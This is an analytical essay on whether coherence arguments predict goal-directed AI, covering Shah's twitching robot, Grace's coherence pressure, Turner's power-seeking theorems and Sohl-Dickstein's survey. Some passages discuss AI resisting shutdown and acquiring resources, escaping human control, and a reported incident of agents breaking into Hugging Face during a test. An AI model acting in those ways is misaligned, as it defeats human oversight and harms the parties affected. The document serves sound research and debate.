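As the risk shrinks, it becomes more likely that she has paid for nothing, but there is always some chance that the penny saved her from hospital. Gustafsson proposes that a rational agent should not pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit. He concedes that this may be less plausible than the principle that an agent shouldn't pay for what it could have kept for free.

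Bales doubts that advanced AI systems will follow Gustafsson's stricter principle. A system that promotes wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and accept a finite loss for any reduction in its probability. A swindler could try to exploit this by promising an infinite benefit in return for £100. But the system would have to compare this offer with other uses of the money, and since the swindler is probably lying, it may well decide that another use would serve its purpose better.

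The commuter has a more practical problem than being swindled. Walking and staying at home also carry some risk of hospital. If she won't trade any of that risk for anything else, she must choose the safest option whenever the risks differ at all, and the speed of the journey almost never matters. An AI system with an absolute rule against risking some harm would be in the same position. Its developers would probably have to let it ignore risks below some threshold. They would do this to make it useful, since nobody can take its money through a series of trades.

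Bales considers dropping continuity from the argument. Mathematicians have formal models of agents that satisfy only the other axioms, and even of agents that satisfy neither continuity nor completeness. But he worries that models with so few constraints might be of little use for predicting what an AI system will do. He is more open to keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as anyone who uses the resulting model remembers that no money pump supports continuity.

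## The view that the conclusion is empty without knowledge of the goals

If every money pump works and an advanced AI system satisfies all four axioms, then some utility function fits everything the system does. In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, objected that this is true of any system. If he is right, people who learn that an AI system will act as an expected utility maximiser learn nothing about how it will behave. Bales agrees, and therefore rejects the last of his three premises, that the conclusion helps people make useful predictions.

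### A robot that only twitches

Shah's best-known example is a robot that twitches because a random number generator drives its motors. Nobody would say that it wants anything. To describe it as a maximiser anyway, let *h* be the history of the world up to some moment and *a* an action the robot could take next, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot does } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

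For simplicity, we treat the random numbers as a list fixed in advance. The robot scores 1, the highest possible score, at every step, so it maximises this function. The same construction works for a program that prints the letter A forever.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* distinguishes Shah's twitching robot from one that is trying to twitch for as long as possible or to make twitching more likely. If a motor burns out in Shah's robot, the robot stops moving, and the utility function that fits its behavior assigns the highest possible utility to stopping at exactly that moment. A robot with either goal might guard its power supply and collect spare motors, and Shah agrees that it would be dangerous.

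The formula needs a small repair if the run can end. Suppose the robot's battery will last ten more steps, and it could spend one of them plugging itself in to gain ninety more. If it just twitches, it scores 10. If it plugged itself in and then went back to twitching, it would score 0 for the first step and 99 for the rest, so the highest score would go to something the robot never does. The repair is to award no points after the first departure from what the robot actually does.

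The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't rule out such a function. Most of its axioms are about lotteries, and an observer who watches a single course of events never sees the robot choose between lotteries. Only transitivity still matters, and the observer can always satisfy it by ranking the actual course of events above all others.

Shah thinks of the theorem as a way to describe choices briefly. To record what a system would choose from every pair of ten outcomes, an observer needs 45 separate facts. If the system's preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten is enough. If they satisfy all four axioms, ten numbers also determine its choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. The twitching function is no shorter than a full record of the robot's behaviour, because it has to list everything the robot does. A utility function helps predict behaviour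 only if someone can specify it before seeing that behaviour.

The reply to Shah accepts that a system can maximise some utility function without being goal-directed, but argues that if modelling a system as a maximiser is a *good idea* for you, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. That is plausible, but you would need to know a good deal about the system to tell that the model was a good idea, and you can't get that knowledge from a theorem.

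Shah attacked only the inference from intelligence to goals. He left room for other reasons to expect AI systems to have goals, such as people wanting to build systems that pursue them, and he later came to think that people will likely build such systems. Grace disagrees with him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), arguing that coherence itself pushes systems toward goal-directed behavior.

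### The fruit cycle with dates on it

Redescribing outcomes can also justify the trades of the agent that paid a penny a swap to go from apple to banana to carrot and back to apple. Bales attaches a time to each fruit, so an apple at time 1 and an apple at time 3 are different outcomes. The trades are then sensible if, for example, the agent values the later apple more than the earlier one by enough to outweigh the pennies it paid.

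| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding an apple | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Holding a banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Holding a carrot | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If each penny is worth 0.1, the agent gets 3 from the fruit and pays 0.3 if it makes all three trades, for a total of 2.7. It gets 1 if it keeps its apple, 0.9 if it stops after one trade, and 1.8 if it stops after two. Its best plan is therefore to pay to go round in a circle, even though its preferences contain no cycle.

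Fixing the utilities doesn't quite solve the problem, because an observer can also adjust the probabilities attributed to the agent. An agent that cares only about money might pay three pence to get its own apple back if it were convinced that the trader gives loyal customers £100. Bales therefore suggests that a useful model must also limit what the system believes, for instance by assuming that its probabilities roughly follow the evidence. That assumption is easier to defend for a capable system than one about its goals, because badly wrong beliefs would hinder it in pursuing almost any goal.

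### Snapshots and whole histories

Attaching dates to fruit may seem illegitimate. One way to rule it out is to assume that an agent cares only about the state of the world at each moment, not how it got that way. Richard Ngo considered this assumption in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and pointed out that the axioms are about an agent's preferences at one time, between options only one of which will ever happen. Yudkowsky's forecast is about an agent's observable behaviour over time. To apply the axioms to behaviour, someone first has to decide what counts as an outcome.

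If outcomes are complete histories, as in Shah's construction, no series of choices is incoherent. Ngo instead treats each snapshot of the universe as an outcome with a fixed value. A coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected total value, counting the next snapshot and whatever it can reach from there. He applies this to Yudkowsky's traveller, which spends $150 on a round trip from San Francisco. If the traveller could have stayed put, and only cares about where it is and what it has, its behaviour is incoherent, as Yudkowsky would say.

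But this definition excludes some reasonable goals. An author might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of the world can't establish whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting honourably also care how outcomes come about.

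The same is true of some designs for AI. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each doing a limited task, instead of a single agent with its own goals. Ngo notes that these services have limits on their time and resources, which cannot be expressed as a preference about single snapshots. Drexler also made a version of the triviality argument, which Bales cites alongside Shah's. If any system can be described as a utility maximiser, so can a translation service that stops at the last page, and the description gives no reason to expect that service to behave like an agent with open-ended ambitions.

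Another difficulty with the snapshot definition is that the traveller never returns to exactly the state it started in. When it gets back to San Francisco, it is older, may be sunburnt, and remembers the journey. The axioms don't imply that these differences are too small to matter. Memories can matter a lot, because an agent that visits a bad place and comes back may have learned something useful. People ignore most such differences in everyday life. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent, even though the second time she gets both an ice cream and a memory of having refused one.

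Ngo concludes that the forecast is meaningful only if people sort outcomes by the features they consider important. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the broad argument. In a revised version, he noticed that an agent indifferent between all snapshots can do anything without being incoherent, so even the snapshot definition rules out nothing unless one also assumes the agent is rarely indifferent.

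### Choosing the outcomes before looking

Robert, Yudkowsky's hospital administrator, can't be excused in any of these ways, because Yudkowsky stipulates at the start that Robert cares only about how many lives he saves. In an exchange with Shah under Yudkowsky's essay, a reviewer argued that coherence arguments are meant to be used this way. The reviewer thought it "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour maximises expected utility. People can always make that claim true by counting whole histories as outcomes, but if they specify which resources a system has and what it uses them for, the claim can turn out to be false of that system.

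The reviewer's example was *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims in search of food and has limited energy. If it could always reach the same food by a route that took less energy but kept using one that took more, it would be wasting energy by any ordinary standard. A biologist could check whether it does this.

Shah agreed. He said that the assumptions needed for a particular system are often easy and obvious, and that with them coherence arguments have real content. He was objecting to a much more abstract argument, which concludes that an AI is dangerous just from the fact that it is intelligent. The reviewer was mostly satisfied with this, but worried that many readers thought Shah was saying that coherence arguments are almost never useful.

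The example of a diesel depot shows how an assumption about outcomes gives the theory content. An AI system runs the depot and sometimes has to choose between deliveries, knowing the probability that each will fail to arrive and leave the tank empty. Each row of the table adds to the assumption in the row above.

| What the system cares about | What it could then do to refute the theory |
|---|---|
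| The complete history of the world | Nothing |
| Only how much diesel is in the tank at midnight | Prefer 1,000 litres for certain to a 90% chance of 5,000, but a 45% chance of 5,000 to a 50% chance of 1,000 |
| More diesel at midnight is always better | Pour ten litres away for no reason |
| Every litre is worth the same | Prefer 1,000 litres for certain to a 90% chance of 5,000 |

The pattern in the second row is the one Yudkowsky used to defend independence. No utility function based on litres at midnight fits both choices. An observer can't explain them by disappointment either, because this row assumes that utility depends only on the amount of diesel. That assumption still allows the system to prefer an empty tank to a full one. The assumption that more is better rules that out, and the last assumption rules out any caution about risk.

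So the theory is easy to refute once someone has decided which outcomes count, but for a real system that decision has to be justified. One commenter on Ngo's essay suggested that the processes which shape an AI system should determine its outcomes. Two histories would count as the same outcome if no training algorithm, company or other process that improves the system was likely to distinguish between them. No developer cares whether a robot twitches left-right-left or right-left-left, so these would be the same outcome, and Shah could no longer construct a function that rewards only one of them.

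Yudkowsky has made a similar reply to Shah. An agent could in principle have an enormous preference for histories that contain circular trades, but he argues that training that rewards later results would remove that preference. He thinks this is also why animals mostly act as though they rank their desires.

Another commenter answered that this argument combines a reason to think an AI system will care about ordinary future outcomes with the claim that, if it does, it will pursue them efficiently. Coherence arguments support only the claim about efficiency. Developers already train AI systems on results, which is a good reason to expect those systems to care about such outcomes, but this is a fact about how people build AI and doesn't follow from the axioms.

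The commenter imagined a school class playing a stock-market game in which none of the pupils cares about finishing with lots of pretend money. They only want the prices to show funny numbers such as 666. There will be easy profits everywhere, and nobody will take them, however clever the pupils are. A critic replied that pupils who waste their money on funny numbers will soon run out, and those who trade sensibly will then dominate the market. This is a fair point about a market in which wealth brings influence, but it again depends on how the market works, and a class in which nobody wants money has no sensible traders to take over.

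Yudkowsky also cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. He took it as a sign that training produces systems that pursue results, rather than systems with strange preferences about the order of their own actions. The break-in is good evidence that AI systems can work towards a result through many steps. It gives little evidence about whether their preferences satisfy the axioms, since people with inconsistent preferences can also carry out break-ins.

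### How much the assumption predicts by itself

Bales accepts that expected utility theory becomes informative if we restrict the utility functions an AI system might have. But the restriction has to describe the system plausibly, which requires some knowledge of its goals, and coherence arguments were attractive largely because they seemed not to need that knowledge.

Once people know the system's goal, they may not need the theory for most of their predictions. Someone who knows that the depot system's goal is to have as much diesel as possible at midnight can already predict that it will order diesel, try to prevent leaks and be reluctant to lend any out. The axioms add a prediction about how it will weigh one risky delivery against another. The predictions that follow from the goal alone are usually more important to people who worry about advanced AI.

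Bales suggests three places to look for restrictions, one of which is present technology. If developers build advanced AI with methods recognisably developed from today's, research on current systems may show what sort of goals those methods tend to produce, and researchers can do those experiments now. However, knowing what training rewarded isn't enough to know what the system will pursue in new circumstances, and small changes to the reward can matter a great deal, as they did for Thornley's coin-collecting agents.

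Another possible restriction is simplicity. Bales suggests that advanced systems may have fairly simple utility functions, either because these take less computation or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity in general. This would exclude most functions of the kind Shah constructed. If a robot chooses between left and right once a second, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of choices in five minutes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store a separate utility for each. But simplicity doesn't exclude all aimless behaviour. A robot that twitches at random is easy to build, and a program that always prints A is even easier, so a preference for simple systems doesn't favour systems with ambitious goals.

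Bales's remaining suggestion is that advanced systems may have goals of *broad scope*, which apply over long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy completely. Omohundro's chess robot has such a goal, but a system whose only goal is to win this afternoon's game doesn't. Broad goals would make the theory informative and important, because they would support Omohundro's predictions about resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. But assuming that systems will have broad goals comes very close to assuming the conclusion people are worried about, so the assumption needs a good deal of evidence of its own. Drexler's services, for example, would be useful without having broad goals.

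Bales considers whether people should give up formal models and simply ask whether advanced AI will have goals, what those goals will be, and whether it will be reasonably good at achieving them. He sees some merit in this, but he would keep expected utility theory and use it alongside informal ideas about goals, game theory for interactions between agents, and models from cognitive science.

### Seeking power without the axioms

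The twitching robot satisfies the axioms and is harmless. An AI system could also violate the axioms, for example by having circular preferences about fruit, and still be very good at stealing passwords. Checking whether a system satisfies the axioms is therefore a poor way to tell whether it is dangerous.

Shah gives another reason to separate the two questions. In a universe without chance, where an AI system could predict the consequences of everything it does, three of the four axioms would impose almost no constraints, because they mainly concern choices between lotteries. The theorem would then show only that the system's preferences are transitive. Yet an AI with bad goals would be at least as dangerous there as in our universe, and it would be odd if that danger followed from transitivity alone.

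He also doubts that a slightly wrong utility function must lead to disaster. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories of the world and 0 to all others, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. This slight error can cause nothing worse than a stubbed toe. The usual warnings concern much more general errors, such as being wrong about whether people want their experiences to be real, in a system that pursues its goals across a wide range of situations.

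Alex Turner, an AI researcher, studied power-seeking mathematically, using agents that move between states, each with a reward drawn at random. He proved that if such an agent acts optimally and gives enough weight to the distant future, then for most assignments of rewards it will tend to move towards states from which it can reach more final states. A minority of assignments make it best to twitch or do nothing. In this limited sense, most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open.

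In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many non-optimal ways of making decisions. A robot that can either switch itself off or stay on and then make tea or coffee illustrates the main idea. The three outcomes are off, tea and coffee, and there are six ways to assign them utilities of 1, 2 and 3.

A robot that chooses the best outcome switches itself off in two of the six cases, and so does a robot that chooses the worst. A third robot accepts any outcome worth at least 2 and picks at random between those that qualify. It never switches itself off in the two cases where being off is worth 1, and does so half the time in the other four, so it also averages one in three. The average is the same for any rule that depends on the utilities and not on the outcomes' names, because each outcome has each utility equally often over the six cases. Staying on leads to two of the three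 outcomes, so on average all these robots stay on two-thirds of the time.

The argument requires that staying on leads to more outcomes than switching off, and that changing the robot's goal can redirect its choice from any outcome to any other. Turner and Tadepalli call such decision-makers *retargetable*. A robot that switches itself off whatever its utilities isn't retargetable, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The argument also gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the utilities. It doesn't require the robot to satisfy the axioms, and the shuffling could be applied to the reward that developers use in training instead of a utility function.

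The main objection to counting rewards equally is that developers don't assign them at random. They choose rewards to get particular behaviour, and might end up with one of the minority of goals that give a system no reason to stay on. Thornley's group chose its reward for roughly this purpose. Turner acknowledged that real rewards may not come from the distribution he assumed in his earlier theorem, but he thought this didn't matter much because the theorem is still very informative about the underlying pressures.

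The count also depends on how outcomes are divided. If "off, facing the door" and "off, facing the window" count as different outcomes, and the robot can choose which way to face only before it switches off, then two of the four outcomes involve being off, and on average the robots will switch themselves off half the time. The direction a switched-off robot faces need not matter to anyone, but we need some knowledge of the robot's likely goals to justify leaving it out of the count.

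## The view that coherence is a pressure with costs, not a destination

Shah's example of a twitching robot shows that coherence by itself rules out no behaviour. Grace accepts this but thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from it. A fact can make an outcome less likely without making it impossible, as a driver's sobriety does for a crash. Coherence could therefore still help forecast how a system will behave.

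Grace argues that an agent with preferences of its own has a reason to remove inconsistencies among them, and that doing so will usually make it better at pursuing roughly what it already wanted. On this view, coherence arguments describe a force that acts on AI systems. How far a system moves depends on how strong the force is and what resists it.

### Paying more for less gym

Grace imagines an assistant bot that signs its owner up to a gym.

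1. It agrees to a membership at $5 a week.
2. It upgrades to a $7 membership, which adds morning classes.
3. It accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings.

The owner now pays $6 a week for a gym she can use only in the evenings, when she could have had an unrestricted membership for $5. An observer who saw only these three purchases could find a utility function that fits them, such as one that values agreeing with salespeople. But if the mechanism behind the purchases favours having a membership, having a better one and having more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, then the bot is wasting money by its own standards, however an observer describes it. The bot has a reason to fix this if it can notice the problem and alter itself, and its owner has a reason to fix it too.

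Shah's construction is only about behaviour, while Grace's argument also covers what produces it. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. From the street the two cars look the same, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually.

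This answer to the charge of emptiness makes the theory harder to apply. Bales defined preferences as dispositions to choose so that nobody would have to look inside an AI system to apply the theory. Grace needs preferences that exist inside the system, separately from any one course of behaviour, and she admits that it isn't always obvious what would count as such a preference. If a system has nothing like preferences, coherence arguments may not apply to it directly.

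The preferences of an AI system's makers could still put pressure on it to change, even if it is coherent. Suppose a system values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days. These preferences are coherent, so the system has no reason of its own to change them. But if its owner has just refused to pay $13 for a red ball, and the system then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have wasted money, and she has a reason to retrain it.

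Grace also needs to show that reform leads towards ordinary goals, since a system could become coherent by acquiring a single overriding wish to twitch. She thinks this is unlikely, because reformed agents will tend to resemble what they were before. An agent that was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve rather than develop an unrelated desire. It will also waste less, much as a company does when it stops rotating between three chief executives who reverse one another's policies.

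Grace offers these as plausible hypotheses that still need investigation. They also depend on where the system starts. She expects AI systems with anything like preferences to begin by caring about normal things such as money, points and clicks. This is an assumption about goals, but it is much weaker than assuming we know a system's exact goals, and developers can partly check it. Shah could fairly reply that the starting point explains why the system has ordinary goals, and that coherence only explains why it gets better at pursuing them.

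### What makes the push strong or weak

Grace describes three ways the force toward coherence can act. An agent may make itself more coherent, the people or training processes that produce it may do so, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. In each case, the force is stronger when an inconsistency has worse consequences.

Suppose a system that schedules deliveries has a cycle in its preferences that wastes £2 on one order in ten thousand. At a million orders a year, the cycle costs £200, and no company will pay an engineer to fix it. At a billion orders a year, it costs £200,000, and a company probably will, unless the fix would make the schedules worse in some other way. Whether a flaw gets corrected can therefore depend on how heavily the system is used.

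Humans still show the Allais pattern, although their ancestors had hundreds of thousands of years to lose it. Grace takes this as evidence that the pressure toward coherence hasn't been overwhelming, but warns against applying it directly to AI. Computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution a very long time, and a system that can edit itself may be able to fix its inconsistencies much more easily than a brain can. Humans may also have been under pressure to *seem* inconsistent, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

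Grace doesn't estimate how strong the force will be, and she doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Going further requires comparing what a system gains and loses by being consistent. Bales makes this comparison when he argues against his own premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation.

### Most swindles need no money pump

An exploitable preference does no harm until someone exploits it. For example, an AI system with circular preferences about a rare mineral loses nothing unless a trader discovers those preferences, is willing to take advantage of them, and has some of the mineral to trade.

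Robert's hospital partly answers this, because lives are lost there without any swindler. Bales concedes in a footnote that ordinary events can also lead an agent through a damaging sequence of choices. But this gives developers a reason to remove only the inconsistencies that ordinary events bring out, and he thinks such limited protection is likely to develop naturally. An inconsistency that ordinary events never bring out matters only if an adversary looks for it.

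An adversary also has easier methods than money pumps. Fraudsters lie to their victims, and professional investors make money from amateurs because they understand the market better. Powerful employers and armed states can often get what they want by threatening people who have no good alternative. None of these methods requires the victim to have circular preferences, so an adversary could switch to them if a system turned out to be immune to money pumps. An AI system that satisfied all four axioms would still buy a fake painting from a good enough forger.

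Bales raises one possibility that could change this. An AI adversary that had obtained another system's code might exploit it in ways that people can't exploit one another. It could test millions of offers on a private copy and then make only the ones that worked, so even an obscure inconsistency could lead to large losses. He leaves open how likely this is, but it seems to be the strongest reason to expect pressure towards consistency in situations that would otherwise rarely arise.

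### What consistency takes away

Developers who spend time making a system consistent could have spent it on something else. If investors with better information are a bigger threat than money pumps, it makes sense for developers to teach the system about financial markets first. With enough effort they might manage both, but Bales doubts that their effort will be unlimited.

Coherence has a less obvious drawback when an AI system helps to build its successor. Suppose the agent with circular preferences about fruit is designing a replacement with transitive ones. The replacement can't keep all three preferences. Say it ranks carrots first, bananas second and apples last. It will now pay a penny to exchange an apple for a carrot. The old system prefers apples to carrots, so by its preferences the replacement is paying to make things worse.

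Bales assumes here that the old system cares which fruit someone ends up with, no matter who it is. If it only cares about its own fruit, the replacement's trades don't matter to it. Leaving the cycle in place also costs three pence per lap. The old system's standards are circular, so they may not settle whether reform is better. Grace notes the same difficulty. She assumes that incoherent creatures will often want to reform, because people do, but isn't sure that they should by their own standards.

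### Acting as if is no easier

Consistency also takes computation. Suppose a system must decide whether to approve each of 60 projects, and the value of each project depends on which of the others go ahead. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, a little over a billion billion. A computer that checked a billion every second would need about 36 years to check them all, and one more project would double that.

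Choosing the best action in a complicated world is typically *NP-hard*. A clever algorithm can often avoid checking every option, but computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. As the problem grows, the hardest cases soon take impossibly long to solve, so such problems are called *intractable*.

Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, argue that intractability limits even an as-if maximiser, which doesn't have to calculate any utilities. Some psychologists defend theories of human reasoning on the grounds that people needn't do the calculations, just as a bird's wing has a nearly ideal shape though the bird knows no aerodynamics. But intractability is a property of the task of getting from each situation to the right choice, whatever mechanism carries it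 out. A neural network full of unconscious habits therefore faces the same limit as a program that adds up utilities. If its choices always matched the best plan, it would have solved the intractable problem somehow.

Training could in principle compute answers in advance and store them, but no stored set would cover every situation a general AI system would face. The range of situations is as open-ended as the range of sentences people can understand, which includes sentences nobody has ever spoken.

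Bales responds that a system could *approximate* a maximiser within its computational limits. This only partly answers the objection. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that guaranteeing an answer close to the best one is often as hard as finding the best one, for example when calculating probabilities in many of the models that psychologists use. A rule of thumb may be fast, but without a guarantee its answers can be arbitrarily far from the ideal, and then an observer would do better to study the rule of thumb rather than the ideal.

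They think restricting the situations is more promising. A problem that is intractable in general can become manageable if certain features of it stay small, just as birds fly well in ordinary winds but fail in a violent enough storm. If each of the 60 projects affected only the next one on the list, a computer could find the best combination almost instantly by working down the list. A system can therefore look exactly like a maximiser in normal conditions but behave very differently outside them. This supports the forecast that AI systems will approximate maximisers in familiar situations, but not the forecast that they will do so everywhere.

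Van Rooij and colleagues were writing about human abilities that take seconds or minutes, whereas an AI system can run for longer on faster machines. But in the exhaustive search, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more project in the same time. Even if a problem is hard in the worst cases, the cases a system actually meets may not be.

It can also be easy to maximise *some* utility function. Shah's twitching robot does it with a random number generator. Bales makes a related point about systems that divide the world into a few broad possibilities. These can maximise expected utility quickly, but they miss distinctions that may matter. A system can easily be coherent if it cares about very little or notices very little, so coherence is hardest for systems with detailed pictures of the world and detailed preferences about it.

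### A board that votes in a circle

Bales credits the economist Phil Trammell with the observation that many successful organisations lack consistent preferences, which suggests that consistency isn't essential to success. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent. A board with money for one of three plans might prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

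| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Pay a dividend | Build a factory | Buy a rival |
| Bob | Build a factory | Buy a rival | Pay a dividend |
| Carol | Buy a rival | Pay a dividend | Build a factory |

Alice and Bob prefer the factory to the rival, Bob and Carol prefer the rival to the dividend, and Carol and Alice prefer the dividend to the factory. Each pair can outvote the third member, so the board's preferences are as circular as those of the agent with the fruit. A consultant who charged a fee for each change of plan could in theory keep collecting fees for ever.

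The chair can more realistically take advantage by choosing which pair to put forward first. If she wants the factory, she can start with the rival against the dividend. The rival wins, then loses to the factory. Starting with a different pair can get her either of the other plans.

Boards survive this, so presumably the problem seldom does much damage, or voting has benefits that make up for it. Democracies also hold their own against other states, even though one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X.

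Corporate boards are good evidence that an agent can succeed without being fully consistent, but weaker evidence about how consistent AI systems will be. A board makes relatively few decisions, and its members would notice if they reversed one three times in a month. They can also refuse to reopen a question once the decision is in the minutes, which protects them much as Thornley's rule protects an agent with preferential gaps. And boards vote partly because shareholders don't want to trust one person with everything. There may be no such reason to accept cycles in a single AI system, although a system that decided by a vote among several models could easily have them.

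### Bees, chimpanzees and people

More capable minds might even find it harder to be consistent. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, because their minds and their worlds are simpler. Bales finds this suggestive. A creature that distinguishes ten options has 120 sets of three in which its preferences could form a cycle, while one that distinguishes a hundred has 161,700. A person may also crave a cigarette while wishing that she didn't, a conflict that simpler animals don't have.

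In *Cognition and Rationality*, Zilhão describes one of the findings behind Stanovich's view. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In a version for chimpanzees, the proposers nearly always made selfish offers, and the responders accepted almost any offer above zero. People, by contrast, often refuse low offers because they find them unfair.

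This is poor evidence that chimpanzees satisfy the axioms better. The axioms don't require anyone to be selfish. A person who gives up a small sum to punish an unfair proposer isn't maximising money, but she may consistently rank "nothing, and he gets nothing" above "a little, and he gets away with it". Zilhão thinks the debate confuses three meanings of "rational": having reasons for what one does, choosing consistently, and behaving in ways that promote survival and reproduction. He concludes that Stanovich's account fails once one separates them.

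Tests of consistency give mixed results, so a small brain evidently does not guarantee coherence. Starlings have passed some of these tests, but *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* reports that both species failed. When researchers added a third, relatively unattractive option to a choice between two others, the animals' relative preference between the original two changed. The jays became more likely to choose the original option that was more similar to the new one. An agent that ranked the options would ignore an extra one that it liked less. This condition differs from the independence axiom, which concerns lotteries.

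### Sixty entities in order of coherence

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed in *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment* that more intelligent agents generally behave less coherently. To test this, he asked for help from 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning.

Four people drew up lists totalling 60 entities, with one person each covering machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, one of whom had also compiled a list, then sorted the entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. The six were asked to judge how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as the pursuit of a single fixed utility function, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

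To reduce bias, Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, shuffled the list for each of them, and had nobody rate both qualities. In the averaged rankings, greater intelligence went with lower coherence among living creatures, among organisations and among machine-learning models. The raters also judged the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. He suggests that evolution may keep an increase in intelligence only if the animal can use it to survive and reproduce. That would be an example of Grace's force acting through selection.

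Sohl-Dickstein calls his survey a pilot experiment, and it records the opinions of a small group of very similar people. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the term differently. A clever creature may also seem incoherent because people don't understand what it is doing. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but that people can follow less of what a crow does. Counting such behaviour as incoherent would be a serious flaw in a test of the claim in Yudkowsky's Arbital article, which concerns mistakes that people can identify, not plans they can't follow.

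In *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a reader of Jakub objected that developers produce AI very differently from how humans and animals came into being, so a trend among creatures needn't continue in machines. The survey did include machines, but only those of early 2023. A later paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*, measures how AI models fail instead of relying on raters' opinions.

Even if the trend is real, less coherent systems aren't necessarily less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests multiplying a system's total capability by the share of it applied coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies nine-tenths of it coherently scores 9, while a less coherent system with a capability of 100 that applies only half of it coherently scores 50. Jakub therefore recommends asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings, whether or not it is coherent.

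Sohl-Dickstein also proposes a better measure for organisms and organisations. A researcher would identify a resource that is scarce for them, such as food, time or money, and estimate how much of it they use for things unconnected with survival and reproduction, or with the organisation's mission. This is close to Omohundro's idea of a vulnerability, and it would test for waste directly. The researcher must also decide what the organism or organisation is for, which determines, for example, whether a peacock's tail counts as waste or as courtship.

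### Coherent where training has reached

Training corrects only the inconsistencies that it exposes, like natural selection in Omohundro's example of the bird. Bales cites a 2019 list by Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, for this limit on training. The list gives ways the Arbital article's thesis could be false. Developers currently improve a system within a training environment, so one might expect the system to resemble a maximiser only in similar environments.

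Suppose developers train a purchasing system on ten years of ordinary prices. It may learn to trade off cost against delay consistently enough that nobody can easily profit at its expense. Then a war closes the main shipping route and prices rise twentyfold. The system has never lost anything through inconsistency at such prices, so its training has not corrected any inconsistency there. Its consistency at ordinary prices may carry over, but the argument from optimisation pressure does not guarantee that it will.

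Deployment widens the range of situations in which a system is pushed towards coherence, because companies retrain systems on the failures that customers report. But a situation that arises only once, with very high stakes, leaves little chance to learn from failure. An opportunity to escape human control might be one. If so, the pressure towards coherence is weakest in the cases that many people most want to forecast. A system might still behave coherently in those cases because it reasons well in general, so this is a weaker reason to doubt the coherence of Yudkowsky's self-examining agent than that of a system with only trained habits.

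Bales ends with a much weaker version of his premise. He suggests that development will push AI systems towards resembling agents that no one can exploit, but he doesn't claim that the resemblance will be close. He argues convincingly that the drawbacks of *complete* immunity to exploitation would probably outweigh the benefits. However, he doesn't estimate where a developer would stop, which could be anywhere from a slight improvement to a system whose remaining flaws no human could find.

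### Theorems that start from performance

Coherence arguments start from consistency and try to reach conclusions about capable systems, whereas Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind start from capability and prove what a system must have learned. In 2024 they proved that an agent which performs nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In 2025 they and two colleagues proved that an agent able to achieve many different multi-step goals must contain a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices.

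To see how the recovery works, suppose a robot pushes a door that sometimes sticks, and an outsider doesn't know the probability that a push opens it. She offers the robot a choice between two goals for the next hundred pushes, either that the door opens at most 50 times or that it opens more than 50 times. If the robot is good at achieving its goals, it picks the one that is more likely to succeed. She then repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 50. If the robot picks "more than" for numbers up to about 70 and "at most" for higher ones, she can infer that the door opens on roughly 70% of pushes. The estimate improves as the robot becomes more reliable and the series of pushes gets longer.

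The proof relies on the robot's observable success, not on the threat of a money pump. The only other assumptions are simplifying ones about the environment, such as that its rules stay the same and its full state is visible to the robot.

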